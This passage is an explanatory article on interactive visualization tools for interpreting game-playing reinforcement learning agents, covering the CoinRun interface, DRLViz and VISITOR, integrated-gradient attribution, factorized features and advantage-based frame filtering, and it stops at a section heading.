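# Interactive visual tools for interpreting neural network agents that play games

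## What these tools display and whom they serve

Interactive visual tools for game-playing agents record what a neural network computes while it plays and let a person search the record. An agent is a trained neural network that repeatedly receives an observation of a game, usually the screen image, and chooses an action. One play of the game from start to end is an episode. Most such agents are trained by reinforcement learning. The game gives a numerical reward for certain events, such as picking up a coin, and a training procedure adjusts the network until it collects more reward per episode. Nobody writes the rules by which the trained network plays. Its score shows how well it plays and a video shows its moves, but the reason for a particular move lies somewhere in the numbers the network computes between receiving an observation and choosing an action. The tools show pictures of those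 numbers beside a timeline of the game so that a person can look for the reason.

### One time step, from image to action

The smallest unit such a timeline can show is a time step, or frame, which consists of one observation and the action the agent chose in response. A network without memory is the simplest case because it chooses each action from the current observation alone. For *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020) trained such a network to play CoinRun, a side-scrolling game in which the player dodges enemies and buzzsaws and collects a coin at the end of the level.

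The observation is a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers. It first passes through five convolutional layers. A convolutional layer moves a set of small pattern detectors over its input and outputs one number for each detector at each position, which is high where the pattern occurs. The number that a unit inside the network outputs for a given observation is called an activation. Three more layers, which have no spatial layout, reduce the result to ten numbers. Nine of these yield the policy, which is the probability the agent gives to each available action. The tenth is the value function, the agent's estimate of the discounted reward still to come. Discounting multiplies a future reward by 0.999 for each step until it arrives, so later rewards count for less. The coin is the only reward in CoinRun, so one can read the value as an estimated chance of finishing the level, reduced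 slightly for delay.

The game program then samples an action from the policy, so the agent doesn't always take the most probable one. Users of a tool that logs only actions therefore can't tell whether a bad action came from a bad policy or an unlucky draw.

Many games show the player only part of what is going on, so an agent needs some memory. In *DRLViz*, Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf (2019) studied an agent in ViZDoom, a research environment built on the 1990s shooter Doom. The agent had to collect four items in a fixed order with only a 90-degree view ahead. At each time step, the simulator supplies an image of 112 by 64 pixels, which convolutional layers condense into 32 small grids of numbers. A recurrent layer combines these grids with the hidden state, the vector of numbers the network carries from one time step to the next, and outputs a new hidden state of 128 numbers. A last layer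 turns the new hidden state into probabilities for five actions, and the trained agent always takes the most probable one.

A tool can record data from any of these stages, as well as facts that the network never received. At every step, Jaunet and colleagues saved the image, the hidden state and the action probabilities. They also saved the agent's position, orientation and health and the items in its field of view, which they took from the simulator. These extra facts matter because the 128 numbers in the hidden state have no labels, so an analyst can only guess what one means by noticing that it rises and falls with something a person can name.

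### Why games differ from image classification

Many of the techniques in these tools began with image classifiers, networks that assign a label to a photograph. An analyst studying a classifier has a fixed set of test photographs, each decision is independent of the others, and each wrong label can be traced to a single photograph. None of these conditions fully holds when a network plays a game.

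The cause of a failure may lie many steps before it. Jaunet and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that receives a large negative reward when it hits a wall. The last action before the crash may have been harmless, and the fault may lie in a sequence of earlier ones. Researchers call the difficulty of tracing a reward back to the actions that produced it the credit assignment problem. It complicates reading a replay as much as training, because the frame where the agent dies often doesn't show the mistake. A partial view of the game makes this harder, since whatever decides the outcome may be off screen when the agent chooses its action.

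Metz, Bykovets and colleagues (2023), in *VISITOR*, a system for exploring many episodes at once, point out that the analyst controls only a game's starting states, and that the situations available to view after that depend on the policy and the game's dynamics. An agent that always turns left at the first junction leaves no record of how it would behave in the right-hand corridor. Retraining the agent changes the record too, so two versions may have few situations in common on which to compare them. *Interactive Visualization for Debugging RL* (2020), which introduces a prototype called Vizarel, similarly contrasts a static dataset, which the model does not affect, with data that the agent keeps generating. It also says that reinforcement learning lacked, at the time, a set of visualization tools comparable to those for supervised learning.

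Explanations are also harder to summarize for game-playing agents than for image classifiers. Researchers can pool a classifier's explanations for every photograph of a dog, but Metz and colleagues see no equally obvious way to group the states of a game. Much of the design work in these tools goes into finding one.

### The parts of a display

An attribution map is a picture of how much each part of the observation, or of a hidden layer, contributed to an output. Drawn over the observation, it is also known as a saliency map. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts the methods for making them into three families:

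- Perturbation methods blur or mask a small region of the image, run the network again and measure how far the output moved.
- Gradient methods calculate, by working backwards through the network, how sensitive the output is to each part of the input.
- Attention methods read the map off a module inside the network that gives some regions more weight than others.

Each map shows attribution for one output. The maps for "jump" and the value function can highlight different things on the same frame, so a display has to make clear which one the viewer has open. Some maps also distinguish positive from negative attribution. For the value function, Hilton and colleagues describe positive attribution as "good news" and negative attribution as "bad news".

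A bright patch over an enemy shows that this region affected the output, but not whether the network was responding to the enemy's shape, its colour or the ledge it was standing on. Feature views help to distinguish these possibilities. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted combination of units, that responds to something in the game, such as a coin. A feature view displays what the feature responds to, usually by searching a few thousand recorded observations for the places where it is most active and cutting out those image patches. If nearly all the patches contain a coin, the analyst labels the feature "coin". The label is a human guess from a handful of examples with little context, and it may name more than one object. One feature in CoinRun was labelled "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform".

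Linked views show the same data in several displays, and selecting something in one updates the others. The CoinRun interface links a timeline of the game to attribution maps and feature views. In DRLViz, moving a slider along a heat map of the agent's memory also updates the game image and the action probabilities. Without linked views, the analyst has to match frame numbers by hand, which is tedious.

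A projection is a two-dimensional map of high-dimensional data, usually made with t-SNE or UMAP, that is designed to keep similar items close together. Each dot typically stands for one time step, and neighbouring dots have similar observations or similar hidden states. This helps users find moments that the network represents similarly, even if they come from different points in an episode or from different episodes. But no flat map can preserve all the distances among points with 128 coordinates, and the axes have no meaning. A cluster is therefore only a reason to look at the frames in it.

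### The scale of the record, and how people get through it

The ViZDoom agent is small and its episodes last at most 525 steps, but 500 steps of its 128-number hidden state contain 64,000 values, not counting images or attribution maps. The table gives the count for each kind of data, calculated from the layer sizes that Jaunet and colleagues report.

| Data | Numbers per step | Numbers in 500 steps |
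|---|---|---|
| Action probabilities | 5 | 2,500 |
| Hidden state | 128 | 64,000 |
| Output of the last convolutional layer | 1,280 | 640,000 |
| One attribution map, one value per pixel | 7,168 | 3,584,000 |
| Colour image | 21,504 | 10,752,000 |

Their saved files averaged about 30 megabytes per episode. A heat map with 64,000 cells fits on one screen, though not comfortably. The CoinRun network has no hidden state, but if its convolutions preserve the width and height of their input, it produces roughly 142,000 activations per step, or 71 million over a 500-step episode. At one pixel per activation, these would fill 34 high-definition screens. Metz and colleagues expect an analyst following an agent through training to need dozens of episodes, each with possibly thousands of steps.

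Designers of visual analytics systems typically organize the work into overview, filtering and detail. The overview summarizes the whole record, for instance as a curve of reward across all episodes. Filtering narrows the record to steps that meet some condition, such as a sharp drop in value or a health pack in view. Detail appears only when the user opens a single frame, which shows the image, the action probabilities and perhaps an attribution map. In practice, users repeat these steps many times.

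How useful a filter is depends on how well the user knows what to look for, and an overview built on reward will steer people towards the moments when reward arrived. These may well be the wrong moments, because the actions that earned the reward may have come earlier.

### Who uses the tools, and what they ask

*Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (2018), a general survey of neural network visualization, divides users by their knowledge of deep learning into model developers, model users and non-experts, though these groups can overlap. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) includes a category of "data experts", who may know their own field very well but not the technical details of the learning algorithms. For games, the useful division is between researchers who trained the agent, game experts without machine-learning training, and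 lay viewers.

Researchers typically want to know what a strong agent attends to, whether it makes its decisions for the right reasons, and how it changes during learning (Greydanus et al., 2018, *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*). The experts Metz and colleagues consulted also wanted to compare agents and find a clear next step for improving them.

Over seven months, Jaunet and colleagues met twelve times with three experts, whose existing methods were simple. They replayed videos and printed out the network's internal values, sometimes only for frames with an item in view, then looked for unusual values. The experts in the VISITOR interviews relied on reward statistics and videos. None regularly used attribution maps, which they considered valuable in principle but had doubts about in practice, and they expected little from reading individual activations.

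DRLViz displays every value in the hidden state, whereas VISITOR shows only how similar internal states are to one another. The interviews are not enough to establish which level of detail is better, because each group consulted only a handful of people, and the VISITOR experts worked with many kinds of agent while DRLViz serves one kind.

Game experts want to understand how the agent plays. A good player of StarCraft, a real-time strategy game, can see that an army left its base too early, and will want to know why the agent lost, which decision was the turning point and what the agent expected to gain. Individual numbers in the network's hidden state don't help this player, so a tool for game experts has to present the agent's decisions in terms of units, territory and moves.

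Lay viewers mostly ask what the agent is trying to do, why it did something strange, and whether to trust it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomized trial built around similar questions. Its 70 participants had no AI expertise; 37 received explanations and 33 did not. The trial tested whether explanations helped people recognize the cause of an agent's failure and whether they affected satisfaction, trust and mental effort.

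An accurate display can still be unhelpful for the question a viewer has. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked 100 online participants which of four goals an agent was pursuing in the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man. With saliency maps they were right 22.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With video clips of the agent acting in similar situations from its training, they were right 53.0% of the time. The saliency maps concerned the next action, but a goal only becomes visible over many actions, so the poor result is evidence that the maps were a bad match for this question and doesn't show that they are unhelpful for every purpose.

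### How few toolkits the literature lists

Interactive tools are a small part of the research on explaining agents. Saulières reviews more than 250 papers, with 2024 as the cutoff year. The survey lists ten works under "visual analysis", the fewest of any approach to explaining an agent's overall policy. Three of the ten map the internal states of Atari-playing networks, two plot simple metrics, and only five are visual toolkits, meaning interfaces with several tools. By comparison, the survey lists 32 works on saliency maps.

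The true number of toolkits is higher than five. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) names DQNViz, DRLViz, DRLIVE and VISITOR. The last two appeared in 2021 and 2023, well before the cutoff, but the survey's toolkit list omits both, along with Vizarel. Saulières started from twelve earlier surveys, followed their citations and searched for words such as "explainable" and "interpretable", a method that could miss papers presented as visualization research. The survey does include the CoinRun interface, but classifies it as a gradient-based saliency method, which describes its mathematics accurately but not its interactivity. Adding all four would bring the total to nine, which is still small compared with 250.

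Saulières describes four of the five tools, including DRLViz, as debugging aids for experts. The exception is PolicyExplainer, a 2021 interface that answers "Why?", "Why not?" and "When?" questions about an agent's actions. It requires a game state made up of features people can already interpret, which rules out agents that play from raw screen images. So none of the five serves non-experts who want to examine that kind of agent.

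## CoinRun: how a timeline, attribution maps and feature views were combined

Most of the design work in the CoinRun interface went into the steps around its saliency map. Hilton and colleagues chose a layer of the network where objects were easy to recognize and computed how much each activation there raised or lowered the agent's value estimate. They then grouped the results into a few coloured features and displayed them for every frame of an episode. Each step discards some information, and users who know what was discarded are less likely to misread the result.

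### The game and the network

OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* introduced CoinRun to measure how well an agent transfers its experience to new situations. The game generates each level at random, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a route. It has to recognize the coin, buzzsaws, enemies that walk left and right, boxes it can land on, and chasms with lava at the bottom. The agent always appears in the centre of the screen while the scenery moves past. Six of its nine actions move it, and the other three do nothing.

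A single image doesn't show which way anything is moving, and this network has no memory of earlier images, so the game paints two small grey squares in the top left corner of each observation. The shade of the first shows the agent's horizontal velocity, from black for full speed left to white for full speed right, and the second shows its vertical velocity. Some of the network's object detectors also respond to these squares, so the squares appear in the feature views.

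Hilton and colleagues gave the network no memory, because with memory a user might have to examine several frames to explain one action. They trained it for about 2 billion time steps. They also cut an existing design from 12 convolutional layers to five, which seemed to improve interpretability more than any other change they made. This concentrated the object detectors in the third layer, which they call layer 2b, whereas in the 12-layer network they were spread over several layers and mixed with detectors that were harder to understand. The display is therefore clear partly because they designed the network to be interpretable, which an analyst who receives a finished agent can't do.

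Each pattern detector in a convolutional layer is called a channel, and layer 2b has 32 of them. If the convolutions preserve the width and height of their input, each channel outputs a 32 by 32 grid of activations, so the layer produces 32,768 per frame. The layers before 2b seemed to hold mostly memorized colour patterns, and the layers after it held mixtures of objects that were hard to name.

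### Attribution at a hidden layer

The idea of computing attribution at a hidden layer came from an interface for image classifiers. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson and colleagues (2018) argued that single pixels are a poor unit for explanation because a pixel's meaning depends so heavily on the pixels around it. At a hidden layer, one can ask whether a floppy ear detected at some position mattered for the label "labrador retriever" or, in CoinRun, whether a buzzsaw detected at some position lowered the value.

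To estimate how much each activation contributed to the output, Olah and colleagues multiplied it by its gradient, which is the rate at which the output would change if that activation rose slightly. This is quick to compute, but the gradient only describes the network at its current activations, and the rate may have been very different at lower ones. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example in which the output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the method gives the input no credit, even though the input is the only reason the output isn't 0. The method could also give a coin detector no credit if a weak coin signal raised the output but a stronger one raised it no further.

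Their alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over a path from a baseline to the actual input. Hilton and colleagues applied it to layer 2b by treating the network as two functions. The first, $A$, computes the layer's activations from an observation $x$. The second, $F$, computes the value from those activations, so that the value of the observation is $V(x) = F(A(x))$. The path starts with every activation at zero and scales them all up together until they reach their actual levels:

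$$\text{attribution}(x) = A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A(x))\, d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path covered, $\nabla F$ is the list of gradients for the activations, and $\odot$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The result has one number for each activation in the layer, so each number corresponds to one channel at one position on the screen.

These attributions add up to $V(x) - F(0)$, the difference between the value of this observation and the value the network would output if every activation in layer 2b were zero. This property is called completeness. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes it as a complete accounting of the change, with each attribution being one portion.

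Suppose a layer has two activations, $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = 2$, and let the output be $F(a_1, a_2) = a_1^2 + a_1 a_2$. The output is 3, compared with 0 at the baseline, so the attributions should add up to 3. The gradient is $2a_1 + a_2$ for the first activation and $a_1$ for the second. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the path, the activations are $\alpha$ and $2\alpha$, so the gradients are $4\alpha$ and $\alpha$. Their averages along the path are 2 and ½. Multiplying these by the activations gives attributions of 2 and 1, which add up to 3.

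Multiplying instead by the gradient at the end of the path, whose components are 4 and 1, gives attributions of 4 and 2. They sum to 6, twice the change they are meant to explain.

A computer can't evaluate the integral exactly for a real network, so Hilton and colleagues approximated it by averaging the gradient at ten points, $\alpha = 0.1, 0.2, \ldots, 1$. These values average 0.55, whereas $\alpha$ averages 0.5 over the full range from 0 to 1, so every attribution in the example comes out 10% too large.

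| Method | First activation | Second activation | Sum (true change: 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, exact | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient times activation | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients, ten points | 2.2 | 1.1 | 3.3 |

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to check that the attributions add up to roughly the right total and to use more points if they don't. In the example, 20 points would reduce the error to 5%, and ten points placed in the middle of each interval (0.05, 0.15 and so on) would remove it. The error in CoinRun may differ from 10% because it depends on how much the network's sensitivity changes along the path.

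An activation is "good news" if it raised the value above the baseline and "bad news" if it lowered it, so both depend on the choice of baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is close to zero, because the attributions then add up to roughly the output itself. In CoinRun, the value with layer 2b silent is of the same order as the agent's average value, so the attributions add up to the difference in value between the current frame and something like a typical one. If the baseline value is 0.90 and the current value is 0.93, the good and bad news add up to 0.03, and the map could be nearly blank even if the agent is almost certain to finish the level.

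Completeness fixes the total attribution but not how it is divided. If the path in the example raised the first activation to its full level before the second, the attributions would be 1 and 2. In the opposite order they would be 3 and 0. The straight path is usually justified by symmetry, as it is the only single path guaranteed to give equal credit to two inputs with identical roles and values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of such arguments, accepts that several sets of axioms lead to the same straight-line method, but points out that each proof fixes the type of method and the path in advance. Olah and colleagues didn't think the choice of path was a dominant concern for high-level features, since in their experience attribution from these features to the output was much more consistent than attribution from the pixels. Their observation applies only partly to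 layer 2b, which is separated from the value by two more convolutional layers and three further layers.

Integrated gradients have an advantage for comparing agents, because two networks that compute the same function always receive the same attributions, however they are wired. Sundararajan and colleagues show that this isn't true of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network one layer at a time. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses that method, along with Grad-CAM, to compare five agents on a later version of CoinRun. Some of the differences between the agents' maps could therefore come from how the networks are wired rather than how the agents play.

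### From 32 channels to a few colours

Each frame has 32,768 signed numbers, too many for a person to read. Adding up the channels at each position produces an ordinary saliency map, which shows where something mattered but not what it was. Adding up the positions for each channel shows what mattered but loses the location. Olah and colleagues thought both kinds of sum discarded too much information, so they used matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers as the product of two much smaller tables.

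For CoinRun, the large table has one column for each of the 32 channels and one row for each position in each observation. Hilton and colleagues sampled a few thousand observations at infrequent intervals from the agent's play, and 2,000 of them would fill about 2 million rows. The factorization approximates this table with a small number of features. Each feature is a set of 32 weights, one per channel, and each row has an amount of each feature. The aim is for the amounts multiplied by the weights to come as close as possible to the original table.

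The CoinRun study used non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), in which no weight or amount can be below zero, so features can add to each other but not cancel out. Olah and colleagues found that this constraint makes the approximation less efficient, but that the resulting groups seem more independent and easier to interpret.

The image classifier interface computes new feature groups for every photograph, and they wouldn't work well on another one. This would be confusing in a game, where the colour for "coin" could mean "platform" one frame later. For CoinRun, Hilton and colleagues instead computed a single set of features from the whole sample, so each colour keeps its meaning within and across episodes.

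The table they factorized held attributions, which can be negative, but NMF only accepts non-negative numbers, so they split each row in two. A row with attributions of 0.03 and −0.01 for two channels becomes one row with 0.03 and 0, and another with 0 and 0.01. Both rows use the same columns, so a coin feature is the same combination of channels whether its attribution is positive or negative, and one colour serves for both. They could also have put the negative parts in 32 extra columns, and a feature could then have had different weights for positive and negative attributions. A related method, semi-nonnegative factorization, constrains only one of the two smaller tables, so it accepts negative entries without splitting. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) used it to find features in language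 models.

Hilton and colleagues also tried factorizing the activations, which would have avoided the problem altogether. They labeled the resulting 16 features by hand, and according to those labels, 12 respond to scenery such as walls, steps, the ends of platforms, the corners of boxes and the edge of the screen. When they factorized attributions into only four features, the labels were "buzzsaw obstacle", "coin", "enemy moving left" and "agent or enemy moving right". None of the 16 activation features is labeled "enemy moving left", although it is hard to play the game without noticing enemies.

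A channel that fires at the end of every platform has large entries in the activation table, whether or not the value function depends on platforms. If the value function doesn't depend on that channel, its entries in the attribution table are close to zero. Factorization favors reproducing the largest numbers, so applying it to the attribution table devotes its few features to the channels that affect the value. With either table, nearly all of each feature's weight tends to fall on a single channel, so the factorization works more like selecting the most relevant channels than blending them.

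This selection is specific to the value function. The agent doesn't use its value estimate to choose actions, so the selection could miss a feature that matters only to the policy.

### Showing what a colour stands for

A colour on the screen is useful only if the user knows what the corresponding feature responds to. The classifier interface used synthetic images to show this. A program starts from random noise and gradually adjusts the image until it strongly activates the chosen part of the network. For a network trained on photographs, the result often shows recognizable textures and parts of objects. For every layer of the CoinRun network except the first, the result was featureless clouds of colour.

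Hilton and colleagues tried to fix this in several ways. They changed how much the program jittered the image between adjustments, penalized extreme colours, and tried other targets, including the directions found by NMF. They also retrained the agent on a version of the game with randomly generated sprites, added noise to its images, and briefly tried training it on deliberately misleading ones. None of these changes made a noticeable difference. They attribute the failure to how little CoinRun demands of the agent's vision. A network can tell a coin from a buzzsaw by a small arrangement of pixels, and this shortcut is reliable on the narrow range of images that the game produces. But the adjustment procedure searches all possible images, where the shortcut behaves unpredictably.

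"Understanding RL Vision" instead used the patches of real observations that activate each feature most strongly, and limited how many could come from the same position so that the examples would vary. These patches look like the game, and a person can label most of them at a glance.

In real patches, an object may appear only because it tends to accompany whatever the network is detecting. Olah and colleagues had chosen synthetic images to guard against this kind of spurious correlation. Showing the strongest examples also gives little information about the weaker ones. All the patches for the feature labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" contain a buzzsaw, but during play the feature often responds to platforms without one. A user who saw only the patches might well label the feature "buzzsaw obstacle".

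Another difficulty is that the screen has a fixed layout. Unlike a dog in a photograph, which can be anywhere, the agent in CoinRun is always in the centre and the velocity squares are always in the top left. A single channel can therefore serve two unrelated purposes in different places. NMF doesn't account for this because it treats every position as just another row.

Hilton and colleagues therefore made a second kind of feature view that tracks position. For each position in turn, the program finds the observation that activates the feature most strongly there, limiting how often it reuses the same observation, and places the patch at that point in a mosaic the shape of the screen. Patches with a weak response are transparent. In the mosaic for the coin feature, the left half is mostly transparent, because the coin is at the end of the level and never appears to the left of the agent.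 However, the top left corner contains white squares, which show that the feature also responds when the agent is running right at full speed. The ordinary patches could easily fail to reveal this.

### Assembling the timeline

The basic display for one frame has four parts: the observation, a map of positive attribution, a map of negative attribution and a legend. Each feature has its own colour, which is the same in both maps, and the legend shows its patches beside its label. Hovering over a legend entry hides the other features in the maps, which helps when several objects are close together and their colours overlap.

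The full interface repeats this for every frame of an episode. It adds video controls and a timeline made of compressed observations, so the user can look for scene changes without playing the whole episode. It also shows the network's outputs and the sampled action at each step, so the user can tell whether a poor action came from an unlucky sample or a bad policy.

Suppose the value drops suddenly a few seconds before the agent dies. The user goes to that frame on the timeline and looks at the negative map, which shows a large patch in the buzzsaw colour. Hovering over "buzzsaw obstacle" in the legend isolates the patch, and the user can check the observation to see whether a buzzsaw is there. Stepping forward shows whether the policy changed in response and which action the program sampled from it. Hilton and colleagues used the interface in much this way to diagnose failures, and later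 edited the network to test what they had found.

Raw attributions would have been hard to see in such a display because they are concentrated in a few places. In one example frame with four features, ten combinations of position and feature accounted for more than 80% of the total attribution, ignoring sign. If the layer's grid is 32 by 32, there are 4,096 such combinations, so an accurate map would be almost blank, with a few bright specks. Only brightness would show how strong each speck was, and a viewer would struggle to judge whether one was twice or five times as strong as another.

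The full interface therefore smooths each attribution over nearby positions. Stronger attributions then cover larger areas, so a viewer can compare them by size. Olah and colleagues had similarly scaled each cell in a grid of feature images by the strength of the activation there. Smoothing shows strength more precisely but position less precisely. The outline of a coloured blob doesn't follow the outline of any object, and a big red circle around a small buzzsaw means a big effect on the value.

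The loss of spatial precision is probably smaller than it seems, since the positions were never exact. Based on the layer sizes, one activation in layer 2b can depend on a 24×24-pixel patch of the observation, which is more than a third of the screen in each direction. Even before smoothing, a bright speck marks the centre of a region that may have influenced the detector, and the decisive pixels could be anywhere inside it.

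Hilton and colleagues also published the network's weights and an expanded interface for every convolutional layer, so anyone can check whether layer 2b is the most readable. The code for *Understanding RL Vision* has an MIT licence, which permits reuse, but nobody changed it between April 2023 and January 2025. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues have archived the code for CoinRun, expect to make no updates, and give installation instructions for TensorFlow 1.12, a 2018 version of the machine-learning library. Browsing the finished interfaces takes much less effort than building one for a new agent.

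### Where the display misleads

Attributions usually have the expected sign, positive for coins and negative for enemies. One exception is a frame where the buzzsaw feature has positive attribution at one position and negative attribution right beside it. Hilton and colleagues' best guess is that this happens because some things regularly appear together in the game.

They illustrate this with coins and long walls, which both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the value should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Because the coin and wall appear together, both solutions would be about equally accurate, so training does little to favor either one. With the second solution, the display would show the wall lowering the value, and a user might conclude that the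 agent sees walls as a danger.

If this guess is right, the attribution map is correct in such cases, because the network really does subtract 1% for the wall. The error comes from reading the wall's attribution by itself, so it is safer to add up the attributions of objects that always occur together before drawing a conclusion about any one of them.

Frames in which the network outputs an extreme value are harder to interpret. In one, the network mistook the agent, crouching against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw, and most features had both substantial positive and substantial negative attribution. Hilton and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but suggest that the features may be interacting in more complicated ways than usual. The ten-point approximation might also contribute, since its error grows as the network's sensitivity changes more along the path. Comparing the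 sum of the attributions with $V(x) - F(0)$ on these frames would show how much of the unusual attribution comes from this error.

The coloured features also fit these frames badly. NMF gives every sampled frame the same weight, so a few unusual ones have almost no influence on which features it finds. Some of their attribution then falls outside all of the features, and the interface displays this remainder as an extra feature, called the residual, so the maps don't omit it. But the residual can be a different mixture of channels each time, so no set of example patches can explain what it means. It tends to be largest in the unusual frames, which are often the ones an analyst most wants to understand.

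## CoinRun: what stepping through frames revealed and how it was checked

Hilton and colleagues used the interface to work out why the agent died in particular levels and to find frames where its value estimate was badly wrong. They then removed two of the labelled features from the network and counted the agent's deaths by cause. These counts are the best evidence that the labels are meaningful, because the earlier findings all depend on a person's reading of coloured maps.

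### Three failures, step by step

The trained agent fails to complete about 1 level in 200. Hilton and colleagues examined a few of these failures, usually found the cause, and published three of the analyses.

In one level, the agent is in mid-air when a walking enemy passes in front of a buzzsaw and hides it. The network has no memory, so while the buzzsaw is hidden it acts as if there were none, and the agent moves too far to the right. When the buzzsaw reappears, the agent can't change course in time to avoid it, because left and right have less effect in mid-air. The mistake happened while the buzzsaw was hidden, but someone who looked only at the collision, where the buzzsaw is in plain view, might conclude that the network can't recognize buzzsaws.

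Another failure depends on a quirk of the controls. Pressing up doesn't make the agent jump until after the next action that isn't up, and pressing down straight after up cancels the jump. Pressing down also makes an agent standing on a box step off it. In this level, the agent was on a box and pressed down, which Hilton and colleagues interpret as an attempt to delay a jump. It stepped off the box and onto an enemy. The log records the down press but not the reason for it, so this explanation involves more guesswork than the one for the hidden buzzsaw.

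In the last example, the agent jumps towards a platform, which moves below the bottom edge of the image while the agent is in the air. With no landing place in view, the network no longer steers far enough to the right, and the agent misses the platform.

A network with memory could have tracked both the hidden buzzsaw and the vanishing platform, but a user would then have had to search its hidden state for the explanation.

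Hilton and colleagues also found that unlucky draws from the policy were often partly responsible. If a fatal action has a 1% chance on each of 20 frames, the agent has an 18% chance of taking it at least once. To separate bad luck from a bad policy, an analyst could restore the game to just before the mistake and let the agent play on from there, repeating this 100 times. The software for *Procgen Benchmark*, a collection of 16 games that includes a newer version of CoinRun, can save and restore a game's state, as this test requires. If the agent died in nearly every replay, the policy would be at fault, whereas one death in 100 would point to bad luck.

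Hilton and colleagues say they cherry-picked the three examples. The examples show that the interface can be used to explain a failure, but not how often this works, because the article doesn't report how many failures they examined or how many stayed unexplained. The examples also don't show which causes are common. A later test on 10,000 levels gives a partial answer. The agent failed 73 of them, and 37 of those failures were collisions with buzzsaws, but this count doesn't distinguish hidden buzzsaws from ones the agent didn't recognize.

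### Using advantage to choose frames

Failures are easy to find because they end the episode, but a harmless mistake is much harder to spot, since the agent still collects the coin and the score looks normal. To search for such mistakes, Hilton and colleagues filtered the frames by generalized advantage estimation (GAE), a calculation they had already used to train the agent.

An action's advantage is how much better it is than what the policy would do on average from the same position. Nobody knows the true advantage, so Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, estimate it from the value function. They begin with the surprise at each step, which they call the residual:

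$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the value at step $t$, $r_t$ is the reward that follows the action, and $\gamma$ is the discount. If things go exactly as the value function predicted, the residual is zero. It is positive if the next frame looks better than expected and negative if it looks worse. The advantage estimate adds up the residuals from the current step onwards, with less weight on later ones:

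$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The second parameter, $\lambda$, controls how quickly the weights shrink. For CoinRun, $\gamma$ is 0.999 and $\lambda$ is 0.95, so each weight is about 0.949 times the one before it, and a residual 13 steps ahead counts about half as much as the current one.

Suppose the coin counts as a reward of 1 and the value rises from 95% to 98% for one frame, then returns to 95%. Assume that no reward arrives during these frames and that the later residuals are zero. The residual is 0.999 × 0.98 − 0.95 = 0.029 on the frame before the spike and 0.999 × 0.95 − 0.98 = −0.031 on the spike frame. The advantage of the spike frame is therefore −0.031, and the advantage of the frame before it is 0.0290 + 0.949 × (−0.0310), which is almost zero.

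| Frame | Value | Residual | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the spike | 95% | +0.0290 | −0.0004 |
| Spike | 98% | −0.0310 | −0.0310 |
| After the spike | 95% | 0 (assumed) | 0 |

Filtering on the residuals alone would flag two frames. Filtering on the advantage flags only the spike, because the fall in value cancels the rise just before it. The advantage can make the action taken during the spike seem bad, although that action may have been perfectly good and the value estimate may be wrong.

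An unusual advantage can also come from a real event, such as an enemy turning round or an unlucky action, so a person still has to inspect the frame. The filter also misses errors that persist from frame to frame. If the value were ten percentage points too high on every frame, each residual would change by only 0.0001 until the episode ended.

### Mistakes that lasted one frame

With this filter and the interface, Hilton and colleagues found two frames in which the value changed in response to an object that wasn't there, which they call hallucinations. In one, the value rose from 95% to 98% for a single time step. The background contained a curved yellow-brown shape next to a wall, and the network responded to it as if it were a coin. The wall may have contributed, since the coin is beside one in ordinary levels.

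The other is the frame where the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw, and the value fell from 94% to 85% for one time step. A real buzzsaw was also on screen, so a user who saw only the drop in value could have blamed the wrong object. The negative attribution map put a larger red circle around the agent than around the buzzsaw. If the value then returned to 94%, the same calculation as above gives this frame an advantage of about +0.09, which makes the agent's action look unusually good when the network had only corrected a false alarm.

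Neither mistake lasted long enough to affect the agent's actions. They are still worth finding because the policy and the value function share every layer except the last, so a longer mistake of the same kind could have changed what the agent did.

Whether a user sees such a frame depends on how they move through the episode. *Procgen Benchmark* gives 15 steps per second as the expected speed for a human player. At that speed, a frame is on screen for 67 milliseconds and a 500-step episode takes 33 seconds. Playing at quarter speed would keep the frame on screen for 267 milliseconds, but the viewer would still have to be looking at the right part of the screen. Skimming makes the frame easier to miss. Someone who views every tenth frame misses a one-frame event nine times in ten and a five-frame event half the time.

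Viewing all 500 frames of an episode for two seconds each would take nearly 17 minutes. The advantage filter narrows these to a few frames but gives only a number for each, so the user needs the attribution maps to see that a patch of background was the cause. Hilton and colleagues found only a couple of hallucinations and don't report how many frames they searched, so their result can't be used to estimate how common these mistakes are.

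### Removing a feature to test its label

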